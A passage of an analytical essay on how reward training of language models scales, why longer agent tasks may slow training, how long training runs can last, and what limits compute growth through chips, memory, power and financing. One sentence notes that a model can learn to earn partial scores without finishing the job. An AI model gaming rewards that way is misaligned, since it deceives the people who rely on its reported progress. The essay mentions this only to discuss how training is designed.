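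Ord largely agreed. The first reasoning models could make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning as the models they came from, and he thinks most of the benefit of reward training comes from this. He is concerned about the cost of inference, because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, and a consumer who pays about a dollar a day won't pay a thousand. Kokotajlo replied that customers will pay much more for a model that can do much longer tasks, and by the end the two disagreed more about prices than about learning.

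Repeated attempts partly test Kokotajlo's claim, since they are another way to use more inference on a problem. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely solved before reward training, Cheng and colleagues gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem. It solved 34% before training on mathematics and 51% afterwards, so for this task even a thousandfold increase in attempts didn't close the gap between the original and trained models. On mathematics, they more often found that the trained model did better with one attempt but the original did better with 1,024. Separate attempts aren't the same as one long chain of reasoning, though, and they only help a user who can tell which attempt is correct.

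They also compared the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after reward training. Training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But about one in eight of the trained model's responses used a method that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may still have been capable of using those methods, since 16 attempts would usually miss a method that it uses 1% of the time.

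### Reward training as an S-curve

The most thorough public measurements of scaling come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), including a single run of 100,000. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and the researchers measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They found that the results follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

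R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the initial score and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In the standard version of the recipe, B was 1.92 and Cmid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With those values, the model makes 79% of its eventual gain by twice Cmid, 93% by four times Cmid, and 99% by ten times Cmid.

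These curves are compatible with the straight lines that Ord saw, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. But the steepness is very different. Khatri and colleagues needed just over four times the compute to go from a fifth to four fifths of the eventual gain, while Ord's rule requires 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80% on AIME. The two aren't directly comparable, because the smaller experiment tested the model on problems from the same collection that it trained on, and its "eventual gain" ended at a score of 61%. Still, the contrast suggests that the 10,000 figure applies to certain models and tests rather than to reward training in general.

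The curve also predicted later results well. For the longest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the next 50,000 followed the curve closely. According to their fitted values, that second half of the run produced only about 5% of the total gain. The power law that researchers usually fit to pretraining did much worse on the same data, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem.

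Some changes raised the ceiling, usually at the cost of a slower start:

| Version of the recipe | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger pretrained model (Llama-4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The row for longer attempts shows that, with the lengthening discussed above, the model took more than four times as long to get halfway but finished 3.5 points higher. The larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of its reward training, which fits Kokotajlo's view that better models have higher ceilings.

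The formula that turns scores into updates could also raise or lower the ceiling. Other choices mostly affected training speed. These included how the program averages over attempts, how it scales the advantages, and whether the chips that generate attempts have to wait for the chips that update the model.

One early ceiling arose because the chips that generated the model's attempts and the chips that trained it rounded numbers slightly differently, and so computed different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Removing this fix from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, because other changes had already made training more stable. A team that had seen only the first curve might have mistaken 52% for a limit of reward training itself. An S-curve from one run gives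 the limit for that model, recipe and set of problems, and companies change all of these between models.

### Results from 2026

Later work supports the S-curve but suggests its ceiling is harder to predict. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same equation to a theorem-proving system that practises partly on problems it generates itself. The fitted ceiling moved by only 1.1% when the researchers randomly left out half the data points, but they still treat this estimate as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

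Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line against log compute, which never levels off. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were accurate for mathematics tests but much less reliable for programming and planning. A company can therefore predict a run's results fairly well on the kind of problem used in training, but less well on other kinds.

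They also cite a report by Meta that scores for its model Muse Spark rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. But a step takes more compute when the model's attempts are longer. If Meta's attempts lengthened as R1-Zero's did, the line would be half as steep when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Experiments in chess provide a more direct test of Ord's claim that reward training is less efficient than pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human games, then gave them reward training on puzzles with known solutions. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights, small enough for the team to try 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training. In these experiments, models with more pretraining performed better at the start of reward training and also gained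 more from each tenfold increase in it. The team found the same pattern in a model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematics.

A company with little compute should use nearly all of it for pretraining, because a weak model gains little from rewards. As the compute budget grew, the best share for reward training grew too, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. If reward training scaled as badly as Ord's million-to-one estimate implies, that share should have shrunk.

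A second measure gives his view some support. When Shen and colleagues gave the larger models 16 attempts at each puzzle instead of one, reward training helped little and sometimes did slight harm, and more pretraining was often the better choice. On easy puzzles, reward training mainly strengthened moves the model already tended to make. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never made, but it also strengthened some wrong ones.

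Chess puzzles are short, and so were the attempts in the other experiments. Cheng and colleagues capped training attempts at 16,384 tokens. Khatri and colleagues allowed up to about 32,000 tokens and left agents for future work. Ord's most worrying figure, one bit per million tokens, is for agents that work for hours before anyone can score the result. Companies that train such agents presumably have the curves but rarely publish them.

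## Why training on longer tasks could take longer

Reward training alternates between having the model attempt tasks and using the scores to adjust it. If an attempt is scored only at the end, the model learns nothing from a week-long project until the week is over. The next attempts should come from the adjusted model, so the updates have to happen in sequence, and extra chips can't shorten an attempt.

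### A thousand updates in sequence

Suppose a training run needs 1,000 updates. (The number varies a lot. R1-Zero took 10,400, while Cheng and colleagues trained for 350.) With 10-minute episodes and one batch of attempts at a time, the run lasts 10,000 minutes, or about a week, ignoring time spent on scoring and updating. The table shows the same calculation for longer episodes, and for a company that runs ten batches at once.

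| Length of an episode | One batch at a time | Ten overlapping batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 17 hours |
| 12 hours | 500 days | 50 days |
| 1 month | 83 years | 8 years |

Steve Newman, a software developer, wrote in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 blog post, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." He was thinking of month-long projects that a model either passes or fails, so each attempt gives roughly one bit of information. A company would run many copies of the model, and ten thousand attempts could give up to ten thousand bits a month. But the results would all arrive at the end of the month, so the company would update the model only twelve times a year.

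Overlapping the batches helps a lot. With ten batches of 12-hour episodes at staggered stages, one batch ends every 72 minutes. But the model is updated nine times while each batch runs, so the batch's attempts come from an older version of the model. Because GRPO limits how far probabilities can move from their old values, the model learns less from old attempts as it changes. A lag of nine updates may do little harm. But fitting 1,000 updates with month-long episodes into one year would require about 83 overlapping batches, and no scores would arrive during the first month.

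### What shortens the wait

An episode lasts as long as the agent takes to do the task, which is usually much less time than a person would need. An agent that works five times as fast as a person, without breaks, finishes a working month of 160 hours in 32 hours. At that speed, a thousand updates take a little under four years, even if the episodes for each update start only after the previous update.

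A company could also try to use fewer updates by making more attempts for each one, since a larger sample gives a more reliable direction. This doesn't always work. When Khatri and colleagues nearly tripled the number of attempts per update, training took more than four times as much compute to reach half of the eventual gain, so the model probably needed more updates.

Partial scores can shorten the wait more directly. A program can test each component of a software project as the agent completes it, and training can use those results weeks before the project ends. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, finds that training is moving towards scores for individual steps as tasks get longer. But somebody has to decide which steps count as progress, and a model can learn to earn partial scores without finishing the job.

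None of these measures speeds up the outside world. A cell culture takes weeks to grow, a customer decides after a year whether to renew a contract, and a new price may take a season to affect sales. If a 30-day task consists of 10 days of work and 20 days of waiting, an infinitely fast agent still needs 20 days. The company can run a thousand such experiments at once and learn from all of them, but an experiment that builds on their results can't start until they end. Partial scores help only if an early sign predicts the final result, as a patient's blood test sometimes predicts recovery.

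### Working out which decisions mattered

Even a quick episode can be hard to learn from if it contains many decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its own workspace. Training on episodes like this would involve little waiting, but a failing score at the end doesn't show which of the 98 actions caused the failure. Researchers call the problem of working out which decisions led to a result "credit assignment".

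The mathematics of an update shows why this gets harder. In simplified form, one attempt pushes the weights by

g = A × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T)

where A is the attempt's advantage, T is the number of decisions, and s_t is the change in the weights that would make decision t more probable. Suppose only one decision affects the result. Once multiplied by A, its term pushes in a consistent direction on average. The terms for the irrelevant decisions push in random directions and cancel out over many attempts. But their variances add up, so an attempt with 1,000 decisions has about 100 times the variance of an attempt with 10. The training program needs about 100 times as many attempts to pick out the useful push equally clearly.

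Real tasks can be better or worse than this. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of final scores can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, because the same action can lead to very different results depending on what happens later. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, rejects any universal rule based on length alone, because the noise also depends on how the decisions relate to each other and what the program compares the score with.

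That comparison is a particular weakness of GRPO, which measures every decision in an attempt against the same group average. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success until it deletes a vital file on turn 10. The next 90 turns may be sensible attempts to recover, but the update discourages them as strongly as it discourages the deletion. Proximal policy optimisation can avoid this because it uses a second network to estimate the chance of success at each point in the task. GRPO works well without that network on mathematics problems, but less well for an agent whose chance of success changes partway through a task.

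Longer tasks also produce fewer successes. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights worked on Sudoku tasks that took at least 5, 10 or 15 steps, with only a pass/fail score at the end. As the tasks got longer, average scores fell and small changes to the model's weights affected them less, so the scores gave less indication of which changes would help.

### Experiments that change only the length

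Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell whether length caused a training failure. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built versions of Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, web navigation and other tasks that kept the same rules and kind of reasoning, and differed only in how many actions an agent needed to succeed. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The agents had more opportunities to make mistakes, so they found successful sequences of actions less often, and it became harder to tell which earlier decisions had led to success or failure.

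This is strong evidence for the slow-training premise, because harder reasoning can't explain the result. But the study also found that letting the agent use actions that bundle several steps, or breaking the goal into subgoals, made training more stable and improved performance on long tasks. Agents that trained with fewer steps could also often handle longer versions of the task without further training.

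Splitting a goal into subgoals may work better for Sudoku than for a large project. Newman points out that when he finishes one part of a software project, he has also learned something about the existing code or the data, and many such small lessons can make him rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, those lessons don't accumulate.

Adding data doesn't reliably overcome the problem either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of making new attempts. Even with up to 1,000 times the usual data, many methods levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the researchers identified the length of the tasks as the main cause. Language models mostly learn from fresh attempts, so the result may not fully apply to them.

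### Making long tasks out of short ones

A company that lacks long training tasks can build them from short ones. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics questions so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In their example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The checker scored only the final answer.

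They trained a model with 3 billion weights for 200 updates on single questions, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five, for a total of 1,000 updates. The table shows its accuracy on chains it had not trained on.

| Questions in the chain | Before training | After training on shorter chains only | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
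| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

On chains of four questions, nearly three quarters of the gain came before the model had trained on any chain that long. On chains of five, nine tenths did. But the order of training was essential. Motwani and colleagues also tried training only on single questions, only on chains of five, and on a random mix of lengths, and reported that none of these improved performance on the longer chains.

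Training in stages works because each stage enables the model to solve the next stage's tasks often enough to learn from them. At 3.6% accuracy, about a quarter of groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with more than half at 9.2%. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes h steps with probability p^h, so the number of attempts needed for one success grows exponentially with length. Adding one step at a time to a chain the model can already complete fairly often avoids most of these attempts.

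The experiment also suggests that long tasks need skills that short ones don't teach. Before training, the model answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues think it was losing track of intermediate results. The trained model also did better than the original on harder mathematics tests, and it stayed ahead when both had up to 128 attempts per problem, so training probably did more than increase how often the model found solutions it could already reach.

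Another study, *R-Horizon* (2025), also used reward training on chained problems and recommends it as a cheap way to improve long reasoning. Neither study shows that chaining is enough to prepare a model for real projects. A chain of five school questions spells out its steps, but an agent on a five-day project has to work them out itself. Even after all 1,000 updates, Motwani's model failed on nine out of ten of the longest chains.

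Researchers have used the same staged approach with agents. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts training a research agent with a low limit on tool use and gradually raises it to 75 turns. An agent allowed 75 turns from the start at first did about as well as one limited to 25, then got worse. Weak agents tend to use the extra turns to continue with an approach that has already failed. *KLong* (2026) raises time limits in stages for a similar reason.

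The best limit on turns depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on a benchmark of tasks that involve several apps, but made training unstable on another benchmark. A method that adjusted the limit during training did best on both. Setting the limit too low also causes trouble. *LexiHorizon* (2026) points out that an agent that reaches the limit before it answers gets no final score to learn from.

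Training in stages, from short episodes to long ones, greatly reduces the wait. Suppose a company does 500 updates with 10-minute episodes, 300 with one-hour episodes, 150 with four-hour episodes and only the last 50 with 12-hour episodes. If it runs one batch at a time, this takes 66 days, compared with 500 days if all 1,000 updates used 12-hour episodes. But if the last 50 updates needed month-long episodes, they alone would take more than four years.

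### Twelve-hour runs

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed team, gives an idea of how agents behave in much longer episodes. It has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, software engineering, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each task, and up to 320 on the longest. ByteDance ran five leading models on every task three times, for 12 hours each time.

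The agents could test their own work any number of times. They could also submit it to a separate judge, which used hidden tests or marking criteria and returned scores or comments. The models' weights didn't change, so EdgeBench measures how well an agent improves its work during a single run, not how quickly reward training improves a model.

The design still shows that attempts at tasks this long can be scored before they finish. ByteDance scored the agents' work at fixed intervals, and the average score across all tasks followed a smooth S-curve against the logarithm of time. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average over the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point out of 100. A company training on such tasks might therefore score attempts at the halfway mark and cut the wait by nearly half.

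But reward training has to score individual attempts, and their progress was far less regular than the average. Some agents made no progress for hours and then had a sudden breakthrough, while others lost ground they had gained. Scoring attempts halfway through would penalize one that was about to succeed. ByteDance also found that agents did better when they kept building on what they had learned than when they started again independently. Many short attempts therefore don't fully replace a long one, which fits Newman's point about subtasks.

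Comparing 12 hours with 57 gives a generous estimate of agents' speed, about five times that of experts, because ByteDance deliberately chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score. The agents also didn't have to wait for real clients or laboratories, because ByteDance imitated clients with written criteria and rounds of feedback, and the scientific tasks used existing data.

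### Why progress has not visibly slowed

Despite these difficulties, AI progress stayed fast as tasks got longer, with time horizons still doubling every few months. In 2026 Patel ran an essay contest, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, and its first question was what the people who had predicted a slowdown had missed. They had expected one because longer tasks should yield less reward signal per unit of compute, and because companies could not immediately repeat the enormous increase in reward training that had produced o1 and o3.

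In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that companies may have learned to use their compute far more efficiently, mostly by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that OpenAI's early training of GPT-4 added up many small values in a 16-bit number format. In that format, 2,048 plus 1 comes out as 2,048, so small additions to a large sum are lost.

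This is plausible, since Khatri and colleagues also raised a ceiling by fixing a rounding problem. It could explain why a weaker signal per unit of compute hasn't slowed progress, but better arithmetic doesn't make a month-long experiment end sooner. Efficiency gains also fit Redwood Research's view that a steady trend depends on a series of hard-won advances. Longer tasks may already be slowing training, with other improvements compensating. In that case, the trend will hold only as long as those improvements continue.

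Goedecke also suggests that progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, because people find it hard to judge a system about as intelligent as they are. That is a fair warning about impressions of chatbots, but it doesn't apply well to time horizons or EdgeBench, which check agents' work against tests and criteria instead of asking people how clever a model seems. He could still be right about work that nobody can check.

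His last suggestion is that models improved in ways other than intelligence, such as better working memory or more familiarity with their tools. He is particularly interested in persistence. Researchers at Apple asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. Goedecke thinks the models failed because, once they worked out that a puzzle needed hundreds of moves, they did not attempt it. His pet theory is that training on longer and longer records of agents at work made models more persistent.

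*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) partly supports this. Agents trained on the shortest recorded attempts gave up too easily, while those trained on recordings about three times as long persisted usefully. Agents trained on recordings four times as long as the shortest persisted too much. On one simple task, this last group succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while agents trained on recordings half as long succeeded in five and took 13. In some failures on another task, the agent wrote a working program, then broke it while correcting a minor formatting issue. Persistence could therefore account for a sudden jump in what agents can do, but a model can only gain it once, so it can't keep time horizons doubling for years.

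Goedecke doesn't mention transfer from short tasks to long ones, which is probably the best explanation. If skills learned in ten-minute episodes also work in ten-hour ones, companies can do most of their training on short episodes. The results of Kim and colleagues and of Motwani and colleagues support this. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves that, under certain conditions, skill at reaching nearby goals extends to distant ones. Roughly, the model has to act the same way whether its target is the distant goal or the next waypoint on the shortest route there. The researchers expect practical methods to achieve this only partly.

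Transfer seems to weaken quickly as tasks get longer than those used in training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate correct solutions to tasks of four actions. It then completed all the four-action tasks, 25% of those with eight actions, and none with sixteen. Before training it had completed none of the eight-action tasks, so some of the skill carried over. The model was small and learned by imitation, and longer tasks gave it more material to keep track of. Still, the pattern fits H1, where training on single questions helped a little with chains of two but not with longer ones. Companies probably have to keep lengthening their training tasks, even if most of the tasks stay short.

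Some skills may not appear in short tasks. Newman says he might begin a two-month project by spending a couple of weeks on prototypes of different approaches, which would make no sense if he had only one month. A model trained only on one-day tasks has never had a reason to do this. Its pretraining data may include descriptions of people doing it, but the model has had no practice in deciding when it's worthwhile.

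The absence of a slowdown so far is also only limited evidence that training won't slow later, because the wait may not yet be long enough to matter. If an agent does a person's eight-hour task in one hour, 1,000 updates run one after another take about six weeks. If episodes last an hour now and double in length every four months, they will reach 12 hours in about 14 months and a full month in a little over three years. Until then, overlapping batches and staged training could avoid most of the delay, except on tasks where the agent has to wait for an experiment or a customer.

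## How long a training run can last and how fast its compute can grow

If a company trained a model for ten years because the tasks took that long to learn, a competitor that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to calculate the longest run worth doing. Their research group, Epoch AI, has since updated the inputs and now estimates that limit at about nine months.

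### The best length for a run

Suppose a company wants the best model it can get by a set date. It buys its chips when the run starts and keeps the same chips and algorithms until the end. Starting later would give it better versions of both but leave less time to train.

The company wants as much effective compute as possible, a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Let g be the continuous rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. A run of length L that ends at time T starts at T − L, so each day of training yields an amount proportional to e^(g(T − L)). Since T doesn't change, over the whole run

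effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this function is proportional to e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. If the run is shorter than that, the company would gain more from an extra month of training than it would lose by starting a month earlier with worse equipment, while for longer runs the loss is bigger.

Published estimates usually give improvement as a yearly multiple. The natural logarithm of that multiple is the continuous rate, and adding the rates for chips and algorithms gives g. Suppose a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, and algorithms get 1.7 times as much out of the same compute. Then g = ln 1.3 + ln 1.7, or about 0.79, and the best run lasts 1/0.79 years, about 15 months. If algorithms instead improve threefold each year, g is about 1.36 and the best run lasts about 9 months.

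| Compute per dollar, yearly multiple | Algorithms, yearly multiple | Best length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | no improvement | 46 months |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 15 months |
| 1.3 | 3 | 9 months |
| 1.49 | 3 | 8 months |
| 1.3 | 10 | 5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues took their figure of 1.7 a year from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI now uses a figure of 3 a year. The 1.49 is Epoch AI's latest estimate for chips, covering 2023 to 2025, and the 10 is an invented figure for a world in which AI does much of the research.

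Faster progress shortens the optimal length of a training run. This weakens the hope that automated research will solve the problem of slow training, because the better the research goes, the shorter each run should be. A nine-month run can fit 1,000 consecutive updates only if each takes less than about six and a half hours.

The formula assumes that more compute can make up for less time, which isn't true of an episode that includes a month-long experiment. A competitor with faster chips would have to wait the month too. It could catch up only if better algorithms let its model learn from fewer updates. If those algorithms improve threefold each year and faster chips don't help, the best run lasts 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. If algorithmic progress doesn't reduce the number of updates, a late starter never catches up, and the formula gives no reason to keep the run short.

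### What happens when runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. With chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of three, Epoch AI estimates that the best length for a run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend reaches that length in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029, so the largest runs may already be that long.

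Once training runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more and better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown five times a year since 2020. Without the factor of 1.4 a year from longer runs, growth would be about 3.6 times a year.

| | Runs keep lengthening | Runs stop lengthening |
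|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| Doubling time | 5.2 months | 6.5 months |
| Growth over three years | 125 times | about 46 times |
| Time to grow a thousandfold | 4.3 years | 5.4 years |

An older breakdown by Epoch AI attributes slightly more of the growth to longer training runs. In it, the speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and training time 1.53 times. Dividing the fivefold growth by 1.53 leaves 3.3 times a year from everything else.

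Either way, growth stays exponential but slows, and the effect on what models can do may be modest. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 11-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If time horizons depended only on effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from four months to about four and a half. Companies could also make up the difference by building data centres faster or by spreading one run across several.

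### Why the limit may not bind

Companies don't plan their runs with this formula. In 95 runs up to 2023 with usable records, the chips had been out for two and a half years on average, so developers were hardly waiting for the newest hardware. They seem to care more about how much a model is still improving and how many customers they'll lose by releasing it late. The longest of those runs lasted six months. Meta's Llama 3 took about three months to train in 2024, and if training time grew 1.4 times a year from there, a run would take a little over eight months by 2027.

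Sevilla and colleagues reply that competition will keep training runs within the limit even if nobody calculates it, because the company whose run is closest to the best length will produce the largest model in any quarter. But the loss from missing the best length is small. If the best length is nine months, a run of four and a half months gets 82% of the maximum effective compute, a three-month run gets 65%, and an eighteen-month run gets 74%. So the formula is good evidence against a four-year run, but it doesn't help much in choosing between six months and twelve.

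It also treats progress as smooth, but chips improve in jumps. Epoch found that compute per dollar barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A company gains little by waiting for better hardware between generations.

A more serious objection is that companies can add new chips in the middle of a run. Sevilla and colleagues worked out several versions of this:

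| What improves while the company waits | New chips during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | no | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
| Chips and budgets | yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | no | 6.5 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | yes | 10.2 months |

When budgets are growing, a company that can't add chips during a training run has a strong reason to wait until it can afford more of them before starting. It no longer has that reason if it can start now and add chips as its budget grows. But the calculation still assumes that the company has to keep its original algorithms, which is why the last figure is months and not years. Sevilla and colleagues added that figure in May 2026, using their old estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is instead three times a year, the same equation gives less than seven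 months.

Reward training also weakens the assumption about algorithms. A company can train a finished model again with new methods, tasks and chips, as OpenAI did if SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all came from GPT-4o. Each round can be short while the training adds up over years. Because the model keeps what it learned in earlier rounds, the company can start now and still use better methods and chips later.

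A company can't easily replace the pretrained model this way. The model's size and design stay roughly the same, and a larger model may have a higher ceiling, as it did in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, so at some point it becomes better to start again. The nine-month limit therefore applies fairly well to a single large pretraining run but poorly to all the reward training that follows. This is probably the most important qualification for slow tasks, because a company could keep collecting month-long episodes from one model after another.

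### Larger projects take longer

Even if a training run can't last much longer, it can use more chips, but companies first have to make those chips and build data centers to house them. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to wait for | Lead time |
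|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | delivery of its own chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Long lead times slow growth if investors insist on seeing what one project earns before they pay for another ten times larger, but not if a company orders the next data centre before it finishes the last one. Epoch expects investors to insist, because the returns are uncertain and a mistake at that scale would be extremely expensive. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

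Growth like this, in which each tenfold increase takes longer than the one before, is slower than any exponential. If the first tenfold increase takes one year, the second two and the third three, compute grows 10-fold a year at first, then 3.2-fold, then 2.2-fold. It never reaches a ceiling.

So far, construction has gone faster than this argument suggests. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When Epoch wrote about lead times, it expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but in its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch projects that Hyperion will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028.

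The same dashboard also shows a possible slowdown. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If nothing larger than Hyperion opens before January 2028, the record will have taken about eleven months to double instead of seven. This evidence is weak because it depends on one planned building, but Epoch did predict a slowdown.

Epoch's forecast covers a company's total compute, and the company could keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of that total. Epoch also says the effect may be only half as large as it estimated. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually took one to two years.

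### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The supply of new AI compute is growing half as fast as training compute. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may come from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

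Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute only while they take a larger share of it, and they could still take much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If those two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

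A single training run uses only a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to around 16 million H100s. At 30% of their top speed, they could together have done that training in a little over a day. Runs could therefore grow much larger, but companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and these uses will limit training well before one run takes up the world's whole supply.

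Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute will grow about as fast as the world's, by a factor of two or three a year. This would slow growth more than training runs no longer getting longer would, but growth would still be exponential.

### Paying for it

Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If the leading companies could no longer increase their share of the total, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute annually, even as compute got cheaper. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

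The leading companies can currently pay for the growth in their compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The total is a little inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so revenue has recently grown faster than spending on compute.

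The cloud companies that own most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. As of June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at that pace. But in August, Epoch concluded from a study of Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

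It will become one eventually unless AI transforms the economy. You and Bye point out that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, and revenue growth may already have slowed a little during 2026.

If investors lost patience and spending stayed flat, the same money would still buy 49% more compute each year at the recent rate of improvement, so purchases of new compute would double every 1.7 years. Spending would have to fall by about a third every year to stop that growth. A financial crash could cause such a fall for a while, but an ordinary shortage of money would only slow the exponential growth.

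### Memory chips and electricity

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they already use nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The supply of AI chips can therefore grow only about as fast as memory production, unless designers find ways to use less memory. Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of these companies' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

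Packaging went through a similar shortage first, and was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The manufacturer, TSMC, raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and packaging fell from 19% to 15% of component spending. Memory makers may not manage the same increase, but the precedent suggests that the memory shortage will slow growth for a few years rather than set a lasting limit.

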